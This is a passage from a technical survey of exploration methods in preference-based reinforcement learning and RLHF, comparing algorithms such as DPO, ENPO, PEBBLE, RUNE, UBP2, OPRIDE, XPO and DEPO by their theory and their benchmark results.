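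ZPG may need a very large number of labels, up to about $H^3d^8/\varepsilon^5$, to find a policy whose squared gradient is at most ε. Doubling the number of parameters, $d$, multiplies this bound by 256. A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy no longer help much, so the arm may still have settled on a mediocre grip.

ZPG can't learn from a finished batch either, because every update needs runs from the current policy and a slightly altered copy of it. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) criticise ZPG for not reusing earlier data and for having no exploration strategy.

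### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) can use a finished batch. Rafailov and co-workers introduced it in 2023 for language models, where x is a prompt and y a response. It starts from the objective of earning a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

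KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving away. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over all possible responses. Solving for the reward gives

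$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. DPO puts the remaining difference into the logistic function and adjusts π to make the labels as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, it minimises the average of

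$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the usual maximum-likelihood fit of a reward, with β times the log-ratio as the reward function. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or planning step, but it still assumes a hidden reward.

The derivation extends to several steps only if the transitions are deterministic. Let V(s) be the best attainable value of the objective from state s onwards, and zero after the last step. The total reward of a run is then

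$$r(\tau)=V(s_1)+\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big).$$

The first term cancels when both runs start in the same state. The last sum measures luck, the difference between where the arm ended up and where it was expected to end up. In text generation this sum is zero, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new word. DPO leaves the sum out, so for the robot arm it treats a cup that happened not to slip as evidence of good actions.

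Comparing two actions in the same state avoids the problem if labellers judge the actions by their expected consequences. Khorasani and colleagues use such comparisons to train their Dual-Feedback Actor, which has a loss like DPO's but no reference model. They prove that it recovers the best policy for an objective that also rewards varied behaviour, if the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model of long-term value. As with REGIME-action, a labeller who can't foresee the actions' consequences will mislead the agent.

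### When no score fits

Suppose the arm can put the cup away in three ways, A, B and C. People prefer A to B in 60 per cent of comparisons, B to C in 70 per cent and C to A in 80 per cent. No score r can match these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The cycle would remain even if repeating an option always produced the same run.

Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people had cyclic preferences. A group can also have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. If a third of the labellers rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

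If people compare every pair equally often in the 60-70-80 example, the Bradley-Terry model gives B and C equal scores and A a score 0.41 lower. It then predicts that B beats A 60 per cent of the time, when A actually beats B 60 per cent of the time. The scores also depend on which pairs people compared. Comparing A with C more often would put C above B, so the exploration plan would influence which policy looks best.

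A *Nash solution* is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Wang and colleagues call it the von Neumann winner:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

A Nash solution always exists if policies may choose at random. In the example, the arm would choose A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and would win half of its comparisons against each option. But the Nash solution can differ from the policy with the highest value when a hidden reward does exist. If the only options are the steady policy worth 0.01 and the risky one worth 0.1, the steady policy is the Nash solution under an error-free labeller's preferences.

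If labels depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues can find an approximate Nash solution with two copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy produces a run, and a labeller compares the final states. The copy whose final state is preferred receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. The algorithm must handle rewards that change over time, because the other copy is learning too.

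*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why such self-play can fail for language models. The game it studies penalises moving away from the reference model, with weight β. INPO, a common method, repeatedly samples responses from the current model, compares them and updates the model. If the reference model almost never produces a good response, INPO may never sample one. For β = 0.01, the paper's theorem implies that there is a problem on which INPO, with 90 per cent probability, is still far from the Nash solution after 1.8 billion samples. That sample count grows exponentially with 1/β.

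Their algorithm, ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer. Each round has three parts:

1. Sample pairs of responses, one from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. Estimate how often each response collected so far beats the current policy.
2. Update the policy to fit these win rates, with an extra term that keeps it close to the previous policy.
3. Choose a new explorer whose responses would reveal the largest remaining disagreement between the current policy and some alternative, relative to their disagreement on the pairs already collected.

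If the log-probabilities are linear in known features, the ratio in the third part is essentially the squared norm that REGIME maximises. But ENPO recomputes this ratio every round, using a policy that depends on earlier answers.

The gap between the best policy found and the Nash solution shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after T rounds, with no factor exponential in 1/β. The analysed version re-estimates all the win rates in every round, so it uses about T⁴/4 comparisons in total, or 26 million for 100 rounds. Nan and colleagues did not try to reduce this number. They tested a lighter version, DENPO.

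They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. With each method at its best setting, DENPO won 58.3 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. INPO won 53.7 per cent, XPO 47.1 and the original model 34.8. At INPO's best step size, DENPO won 52.0 per cent, slightly less than INPO. Its advantage came from larger steps, which made INPO worse than the original model. The term that keeps the policy close to its predecessor may therefore matter as much as the explorer.

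INPO also did far better than the worst case suggests. It performed best with β = 0.0025, where the theorem doesn't rule out failure even with 10⁴¹ samples. A reward model labeled the training data, so the preferences came from a score and contained no real cycles. The experiment shows that the method can train a language model, but it doesn't test the cyclic preferences that motivate Nash methods.

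### What a second task can reuse

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. ε is the loss in value for the first three methods, the squared gradient for ZPG and the gap to the Nash solution for ENPO. The dimension d is the number of reward features for REGIME and the number of policy parameters for ZPG.

| Method | Main assumptions | Labels | Computation | Old recordings in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
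| REGIME | Linear reward, Bradley-Terry | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, without powers of H | NP-hard search for pairs, then planning | People relabel the same pairs |
| P2R, tabular | Known link function | $\kappa^2H^2S^2A^2/\varepsilon^2$ | One ordinary learning algorithm | Partly useful, since the runs favour the first task |
| PEPS | Better policies win more often | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | One learning problem and one bandit per state | Two-phase version keeps the policies for reaching states |
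| BSAD | Error-free answers about batches | $SA^3H^3/p^2$ | Simple table updates | New duels needed |
| ZPG | Known link function, smooth value | $H^3d^8/\varepsilon^5$ | Simple updates, no planning | New runs needed |
| DPO | Bradley-Terry, deterministic transitions | Depends on coverage | One supervised fit | People relabel the same pairs |
| ENPO | Win probabilities only, rich enough policy class | About $1/\varepsilon^8$, without β | Two policy searches per round | New comparisons needed |

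REGIME and DPO suit reward-agnostic exploration best, because both can learn from pairs that the arm recorded before anyone answered a question. With a separate reward, the engineers can also adapt to a new gripper by learning the new transition probabilities and planning again with the old reward. DPO's policy would need new training, because it combines what people want with how the old gripper moved.

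### Whether skipping the reward model helps

Zhang and colleagues argue that reward models overfit their labels and fail on behaviour outside the data, and that learning directly from preferences may avoid both problems. Their experiment compares BSAD with P2R and with REGIME, using pessimistic planning, on a two-step problem with rare large rewards. BSAD learned faster than either and almost matched an algorithm given the true reward. It took 0.17 seconds, compared with 5.9 for P2R and 4.6 for REGIME.

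A problem with a handful of states is a poor test of distribution shift, because the agent soon visits all of them. BSAD also relies on error-free answers about the averages of whole batches, and these answers provide much more information than ordinary labels. Its success may therefore be due more to the kind of label than to the absence of a reward model.

Zhang and Ying's test is more informative because it includes several direct methods. An agent moves for 20 steps on a grid of 25 squares, and each move goes the opposite way with probability 0.4. All methods used 1,000 pairs of runs between policy updates, with 1,000 simulated labellers for each pair. The final policies earned these average rewards under Bradley-Terry labels:

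| Method | Separate reward model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | No | 1.94 |
| Reward model with PPO | Yes | 1.80 |
| Online DPO | No | 1.71 |
| DPO | No | −4.13 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, which comes from repeated evaluation of the policies and so doesn't measure variation between training runs. ZPG's lead grew when the labels followed a different preference model, but ZPG used the correct link function, while the reward model and both versions of DPO still assumed Bradley-Terry.

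Online and ordinary DPO use the same loss, which is invalid on this grid because moves are random. Online DPO, which collects new runs from the current policy, still came close to the reward model, but ordinary DPO failed badly. The failure is therefore more likely due to poor coverage around a weak reference policy than to the invalid loss. Having no reward model didn't protect DPO from poor coverage.

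DPO can also overfit. If the labels are unanimous, it can keep lowering its loss by making the rejected response ever less likely, which is the same problem an unrestricted reward fit has. Khorasani and colleagues note that DPO tends to produce nearly deterministic models. ZPG is less exposed to both problems because it collects new labels near the current policy at every update, but on this grid it used a million labels per update.

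## Tests on simulated robots

REGIME's label bounds assume that designers can list the features people care about. Designers usually have no such list for a robot arm controlled by a neural network, so the reward model has to learn the features from the labels too. Most tests of exploration in this setting use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons or pushes objects. A program, rather than a person, usually gives the labels by comparing two clips' total reward under the simulator's built-in reward function.

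### Practice before the first label

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, describes an early neural-network system that explores before anyone labels anything. It works as follows:

1. Let the agent practise without labels. It earns an invented reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This roughly maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread.
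2. Pick pairs of short clips from the recordings, for example pairs on which several reward models disagree, and have a labeller compare them.
3. Fit the reward models to all labels so far.
4. Recalculate the reward of every stored step with the new models, and continue training the policy on old and new experience together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label budget runs out, then keep training on the final reward.

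Recalculating the rewards in step 4 lets the agent reuse old experience. Otherwise, the policy would learn partly from rewards that an outdated model had assigned.

Only the first stage is reward-agnostic. It resembles formal reward-free exploration but does not guarantee that the agent will cover every reachable state. In later experiments with PEBBLE, this stage lasted only 9,000 steps, enough for 180 separate clips of 50 steps, and labels influenced everything the agent did afterward.

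Lee and co-workers tested the value of this practice by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk with and without it, using 1,400 labels and ten training runs. With practice, the robot learned faster and walked better in the end. One likely reason is that an untrained robot mostly twitches and falls over, so labels on its first clips provide little information about good walking.

This is direct evidence that exploring before labelling can help a neural network, but it comes from a single task. Practice both gives the labeller more varied clips and gives the policy a head start in controlling the legs. Separating these effects would have required a third group of robots that learned from the varied clips but started with an untrained policy.

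Muslimani and Taylor's *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* uses unlabelled recordings of poor behaviour for pre-training, so that the agent needs less human feedback later.

### Novel states or uncertain rewards

After the first labels arrive, the agent can keep looking for unfamiliar states or concentrate on behaviour whose reward is still unclear. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to PEBBLE wherever three learned reward models disagree:

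$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a)+\beta_t\,\text{std}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a).$$

The three networks learn from the same labels but start with different random weights. They tend to agree about behaviour similar to what people have already labelled, so the bonus depends on the labels. If the labels already make clear that nobody wants the arm under the table, RUNE gives it little bonus for going back there, even if it has never reached some corners of that space.

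The bonus is small, at most about 0.06 per step, because each network's output lies between −1 and 1 and β starts at 0.05. β then halves every 700 to 70,000 training steps, depending on the setting.

Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three bonuses that don't use labels. The first rewards distance from earlier states, the second disagreement among models that predict the next state, and the third errors in such predictions. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster on the Meta-World tasks, but RUNE helped more on every task in the comparison. Each result is an average over five training runs.

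This favours reward-dependent exploration, but the comparison has limits. Every agent had already explored without labels as part of PEBBLE, so the novelty bonuses could only add to that exploration. All bonuses also started with a weight of 0.05, although distances between states and disagreements about rewards have different units. A different weight might have suited the novelty bonuses better. Every agent also received labels throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent finished exploring before the first label.

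The same paper tested whether RUNE saves labels. The table gives the share of successful attempts at the end of training:

| Task | Full label budget | PEBBLE, full budget | PEBBLE, half budget | With RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
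| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |

RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. But PEBBLE itself often did only slightly worse with half the labels, and when both methods had all the labels, RUNE's final result was no different from PEBBLE's on Door Open or Door Close.

Five runs are also too few to measure differences of this size. On Door Close with 500 labels, PEBBLE's average was 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. RUNE's five runs all succeeded, but if each had only an 80 per cent chance of success, all five would still succeed about a third of the time.

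### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

*UBP2*, from June 2026, describes a system with separate groups of models that learn to predict the reward, the environment's response to an action and the long-term value of a state. At each step, the system simulates hundreds of action sequences, 7 or 11 steps long, and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for disagreement within each group of models. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then the system plans again. Once the labels run out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

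UBP2 had between 500 and 10,000 simulated labels per task on ten Meta-World tasks, with 10 or 15 training runs per task. Scores are success rates averaged over a million steps of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. UBP2 averaged 76.1 per cent. MBP, a version of UBP2 without the bonuses or the special method of choosing clips, averaged 62.6 per cent. Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE, which don't learn to predict the environment, averaged 61.6 and 60.8 per cent.

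The largest gain was on Drawer Open, where UBP2 scored 77.7 and RUNE 35.9. RUNE scored higher on Coffee Button, with 90.4 to UBP2's 86.2, and the two scored almost the same on Sweep Into. UBP2 also did worse than the methods without a prediction model on Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated animal uses camera images to learn to run.

Tuning accounts for some of the results. The researchers chose the planning length separately for each task. On Sweep Into, planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 would have cut UBP2's score from 36.4 to 15.0, well below RUNE's.

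They also switched the bonuses on and off in different combinations. This tests reward-agnostic exploration more directly than the overall comparison, because uncertainty about the environment's response doesn't depend on labels:

| Bonuses used in planning | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward, environment and value | 76.1% |
| Environment and value | 75.5% |
| Reward and environment | 74.3% |
| Value only | 72.5% |
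| Environment only | 70.8% |
| Reward and value | 69.8% |
| Reward only | 67.7% |

Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered the score by 0.6 points, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered it by 6.3. On Door Open, the system scored higher without the reward-uncertainty bonus (84.5 instead of 70.7). This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found uncertainty about the reward more useful than novelty. The results may differ because wrong predictions of what its actions will do are more harmful to a planner, while RUNE's agent learns from real experience and doesn't need such predictions.

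The reward still mattered for choosing clips to label. UBP2 scores each pair by adding the models' average predicted probability that the first clip is preferred to their disagreement about that probability. Going back to a simpler way of choosing pairs lowered average performance from 76.1 to 69.3.

This scoring rule is odd under the Bradley-Terry model. If all models give the first clip a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, the pair scores 0.99. If half give it 20 per cent and half 80 per cent, the pair scores only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, although a label would be far more informative. Swapping the clips can also change a pair's score. Yet on difficult tasks, the rule did better than choosing pairs with high disagreement or pairs whose predicted outcome was close to even. Choosing nearly even pairs gave a success rate of only 0.1 per cent on Door Open, possibly because two useless clips also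 look evenly matched.

After training, uncertainty was a poor guide to which behaviour the arm should avoid. When the researchers reversed the bonuses so that the arm avoided uncertain behaviour, its score on Drawer Open fell from 77.7 to 30.8. In theory, this kind of pessimism can protect a planner from overestimated rewards, but only if the models are uncertain where the rewards are overestimated.

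### Ten labels from a fixed dataset

*OPRIDE*, from April 2026, avoids exploration altogether by choosing clips from existing recordings. Its algorithm trains two reward models on the labels so far and a value function for each. It then asks about the two clips for which the value functions disagree most about the difference in value:

$$\big|\big(V_1(\tau^1)-V_2(\tau^1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau^2)-V_2(\tau^2)\big)\big| .$$

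Value works better than reward here because some uncertain rewards don't affect the choice of policy. For example, the models may disagree about which of two ways of dropping the cup is worse, but the arm should avoid both. After labelling, the algorithm also plans over a shorter horizon wherever its value estimates disagree strongly, to limit the effect of overestimated rewards.

The researchers tested OPRIDE on 24 Meta-World tasks, using ten simulated labels per task and five training runs. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, OPRIDE averaged 61. The next best method, Information Directed Reward Learning, averaged 53, and Preference Transformer, whose code OPRIDE builds on, averaged 36. OPRIDE had the highest score on 18 tasks and tied on one. It scored well below Information Directed Reward Learning on Basketball (61.4 against 82.7), and also fell short of the top score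 on Lever Pull, Soccer and Door Unlock.

To test the effect of the choice of questions, the researchers kept the shorter planning and changed only how the algorithm picked pairs of clips. The average score over seven tasks was 58 with random pairs, 57 with the pairs that had the most disagreement about reward, and 83 with OPRIDE's pairs. Most of the gain came from two tasks, Sweep and Peg Insert Side. On Button Press Wall, random pairs did as well as OPRIDE's.

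Choosing pairs at random is reward-agnostic, so OPRIDE's advantage suggests that early answers can greatly improve later questions. But random choice is a weak form of reward-agnostic selection. Only 50 of the 1,000 recorded runs for each task came from a reasonably good script, and the rest took random actions most of the time. If each clip comes from a random run, ten random pairs have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the good runs. Choosing pairs by the clips' features could avoid this without using labels, but the researchers didn't test that.

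Some tasks hardly need labels. Algorithms that learn from recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can succeed even with a meaningless reward. On Push, setting every reward to zero gave a score of 57.5. With ten labels, OPRIDE scored 59.1 in the main results but 50.9 in a separate test of label budgets, so it isn't clear that the labels helped. On Soccer, training on the opposite of the true reward gave 44.0, almost the same as OPRIDE's 45.4. Labels made a large difference on Coffee Push, where a zero reward gave 7.6 and OPRIDE scored 59.4.

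The score on Push rose to 76.8 with 20 labels and 84.0 with 100. On Coffee Push, 100 labels were hardly better than 10.

### What simulated labellers hide

The simulated labellers in the RUNE experiments never make mistakes. With only ten labels, one mistake could matter a great deal. If a person answers wrongly one time in ten, a batch of ten labels has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one error. In OPRIDE, an early error also influences which questions come next. An agent that explores before labelling can still learn the wrong reward from a bad answer, but the answer can't change which behaviour the agent records.

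B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and co-workers, provides simulated labellers with more human weaknesses:

- A *mistaken* labeller sometimes gives the opposite of the right answer, which makes large differences in reward look smaller.
- A *short-sighted* labeller gives more weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts 10 per cent less than the next, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip have about 65 per cent of the total weight. Careful handling at the start then goes almost unnoticed.
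- An *indifferent* labeller calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

Indifference probably matters most early in training. Suppose the arm fails to reach the drawer in both clips, but its gripper ends up three millimetres closer in one. A program that compares total rewards can detect the difference and guide the arm towards the handle. A person would see two failures and call it a tie. Reward-agnostic practice could produce clips with differences that people can see, so it might be more valuable with people than these experiments suggest.

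Simulated labellers also don't get tired. UBP2 used 10,000 labels on Hammer, which would take one person about 11 hours at four seconds per answer, and still averaged only 29.9 per cent success during training. The clips were only ten steps long, which could be too short for a person to judge on a fast-moving robot.

Tests with people are much smaller. In *PEBBLE*, the researchers themselves trained the robots, using between 50 and 200 labels per behaviour. They knew how the system learned, so their answers may have been more useful than those of ordinary users. *OPRIDE* recruited 15 experienced players, each of whom made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. Its method did best on every game and scored 257 on Breakout, compared with 154 for the next best method. This is encouraging evidence that the method can cope with human labels, but the test used 750 labels per game, far more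 than ten, and involved no robots.

Neither test compared people's labels on clips from reward-agnostic exploration with their labels on clips from an agent guided by earlier labels, so it is unknown which clips people find easier to judge.

### How far the systems are from the theory

The robot systems break most of the assumptions behind REGIME's guarantee:

| REGIME's theorem | The robot systems |
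|---|---|
| The reward is a weighted sum of known features | Neural networks learn the reward |
| Labels contain Bradley-Terry noise | Most labels come from an error-free program |
| Labelling starts after exploration ends | PEBBLE, RUNE and UBP2 use labels to guide exploration, and OPRIDE uses existing recordings |
| Pairs cover every direction in feature space | Disagreement or predicted success determines the pairs |
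| A planner finds the best policy for the estimated reward | The learning algorithms have no such guarantee |

Error-free labels don't show how much better one trajectory is than another, so the size of the learned rewards depends largely on limits built into the networks. The arms still learned to open doors, probably because these tasks rarely require weighing a small gain against a serious risk. Carrying a glass, which requires balancing speed against safety, would better test the problem that κ measures.

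UBP2 and OPRIDE have their own theorems, but these don't explain the experiments either. UBP2's regret bound assumes that the models' uncertainty reliably covers their errors, and the paper acknowledges that groups of neural networks may not satisfy this. OPRIDE's bound contains κ, which can be enormous. With rewards of up to 1 per step and the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward can reach 100, which makes κ larger than 10⁸⁶ under the paper's definition. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for ten labels.

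PEBBLE's robot test supports the broad idea that an agent should practise before asking for labels, and UBP2's suggests that exploring how the environment responds is useful even when labels are available. Neither test can confirm how the number of labels should grow with the number of features, or whether one batch of questions planned in advance can replace questions asked during training.

To find out, researchers could let several robots practise without labels for different lengths of time, then have people label a single batch of clips from each. They would compare the results with PEBBLE's, using the same number of labels and environment steps. OPRIDE's experiments come closest to this because their recordings were made before any labelling, but in those recordings a script was already controlling the arm to do each task. An agent exploring on its own would first have to discover that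 behaviour.

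## Choosing comparisons for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The next state is always the current text with the new token added at the end, so there are no transition probabilities to learn, as there would be for a robot arm handling a cup that sometimes slips.

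This removes REGIME's largest theoretical advantage, which was to save the labels that an online algorithm spends while learning how the environment responds.

Good answers can still be hard to find, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Collecting comparisons involves choosing the prompts, the responses the model should write and the two responses a labeller should compare. Most methods take the prompts from a fixed list and choose only the responses.

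When a language model uses tools, its transitions are unknown again. After a web search, for example, the next state includes text that the model didn't write. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues still holds if the same action always produces the same result, as when an agent runs a program in an identical sandbox each time. It doesn't cover a live website or a user whose reply may vary, because it builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which assumes deterministic transitions. Exploring without labels could again reduce the number of labels needed for these agents, because they could learn what their tools return before anyone compares their work.

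### Optimism in one extra term

The simplest fixed batch has two responses to each prompt, both from the initial model. Labellers compare all the pairs, and DPO then trains the model on their preferences. This is reward-agnostic, but the batch contains only what the initial model tends to write. Online DPO instead draws new pairs from the current model after each update.

Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because unusual responses appear only by chance. They prove that it can fail even with two possible answers, if the reference model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

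Their remedy, XPO, has three steps per round:

1. Draw one response to a prompt from the current model and one, $\tilde y$, from the reference model.
2. Have a labeller compare them.
3. Retrain the model by minimising the usual DPO loss on all labels so far, plus the term

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

The new term makes the reference model's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. This is optimistic because, in DPO, β times a response's log-ratio to the reference model represents its reward minus the best attainable value for the prompt. Making one of these responses less likely without changing its estimated reward amounts to assuming that the best value is higher, and therefore that better responses exist. Later labels support or correct that assumption.

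The number of labels XPO needs grows with a measure of how well a single, ideally chosen sampling distribution could cover every candidate policy, rather than exponentially with 1/β. In the two-answer example this measure is at most 2, because choosing by coin flip covers both answers. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, a weakness that SE-POPO later removed. The extra term also makes the training objective non-convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the required policy efficiently.

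### Labels on the wrong pair

Optimism directs the model towards responses with uncertain rewards, but a label reduces uncertainty only about the difference between the rewards of the two responses in the pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic exploration can fail badly as a result.

Their first example concerns VPO, a method similar to XPO that draws both responses from the current policy. There are three answers to a single prompt. A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the reference model gives all three equally often. VPO measures possible improvements against a fixed "calibration" policy, which in the simplest version of the example always answers A. Learning can then stall as follows:

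1. In the first round, both responses come from the uniform policy. With probability 4/9, neither is A.
2. The label therefore contains no information about A.
3. Among the rewards that fit the labels, VPO favours those that promise the largest improvement over A. It gives A the lowest possible reward, 0, and the better-looking of B and C the highest, $r_{\max}$.
4. The next policy answers A with probability at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. With $r_{\max}=1$ and β = 0.05, this is about one in 485 million.
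5. The next pair again almost certainly leaves out A, and the cycle repeats.

With a probability of at least 16 per cent, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, which in this case is round 243 million. VPO correctly treats the difference between A and the others as uncertain, but it keeps comparing B with C.

Drawing the second response from the calibration policy instead, as XPO does with the reference model, can also fail. In Li and Yan's second example, A has a reward of 0, B has $r_{\max}$ and C has $r_{\max}-2$. The reference model nearly always answers A and gives B and C a probability of only 1/m each. XPO therefore compares B with A and C with A. B and C both beat A almost every time, so the labels don't show that B is better than C.

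With $r_{\max}=10$ and m = 10,000, this can last for 10,000 rounds with probability at least 1/64. The theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 per round, but when β is small the actual loss is close to 1, because the policy picks C half the time. Eleven direct comparisons between B and C would favour B with probability above 99 per cent.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and measure possible improvements against the current policy. The opponent then improves along with the model. PR-LSVI and RPO, the randomised algorithms described earlier, also compare each new policy with the previous one. The regret of Li and Yan's method grows as

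$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of possible answers and the reward range. When β is above zero, the bound also depends on how strongly the reference model favours bad answers over good ones. The power of T is 1/2 when β is zero and 2/3 when β is 1. For β = 0.02, close to the values Li and Yan cite for an early OpenAI model, a million rounds give a factor of about 1,070, compared with 1,000 for ordinary √T regret.

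The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and the bound grows at least as the square of the length of that list, so it is meaningless for 10⁵⁰⁰ answers. The examples also aren't evidence against fixed batches, because with three answers, a plan that compares every pair a few dozen times would solve both. REGIME's rule would also compare A with B or C right after comparing B with C.

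Other theoretical work suggests that online learning needs no bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that regret grows only as log T when the model follows its current estimates. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which regret stays bounded. The penalty for leaving the reference model helps because it stops any response's probability from falling to zero. If no reward exceeds B in absolute value, each response keeps at least $e^{-2B/\beta}$ of its original probability. For B = 1 and β = 0.05, that fraction is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so bounded regret can still be enormous, and such a guarantee is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example of online DPO failing.

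### A bonus built from past comparisons

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues present DEPO, a method that tracks what earlier comparisons have covered. DEPO represents each response by averaging the language model's internal activations over its tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. This representation comes from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). The bonus for a pair is a scaling factor times REGIME's norm of ψ, where ψ is the difference between the two representations. The design matrix in this norm doesn't depend on which response won, but DEPO isn't reward-agnostic, because the model that writes the responses was trained on earlier labels.

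The theory gives little reason to expect fewer labels. Without further assumptions, the exploration part of the regret bound grows as $d\sqrt T$, where d is the number of features. If the comparisons cover every direction with an average strength of at least g, it grows as $\sqrt{dT/g}$. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it is never smaller than $d\sqrt T$, at least before constants and logarithms, because they also assume that ψ has length at most 1. The strengths in all d directions then add up to at most 1, so g can't exceed 1/d.

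In the main experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. A separate test trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model, using the number of software tests each program passed to decide which was better. The table gives final scores in per cent:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts | Medium coding problems solved |
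|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 91.2 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| POPO, the basis of SE-POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 18.8 |

DEPO leads in every column, mostly by small margins, but it isn't clear that the bonus is responsible. In the training objective that Zhang and colleagues actually use, the bonus only changes how strongly the model learns from responses it has already drawn. With their chosen setting, a typical pair gets a bonus of about 0.02, which changes this strength by at most 2 per cent, though poorly covered pairs get a larger bonus.

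The test of different exploration weights also raises doubts. As the weight approaches zero, DEPO becomes online DPO, so DEPO with a small weight should score between online DPO and DEPO at its usual weight. But at a tenth of the usual weight, DEPO's average reward on general prompts was −1.06, well below online DPO's −0.02. Differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the advantage in the table.

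The same paper includes a more direct test of Li and Yan's point about opponents. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current model, and −2.63 when one came from the previous model and the other from the reference model. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5 and 91.7 per cent.

### Asking where a hundred estimates disagree

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a conventional one that used 200,000.

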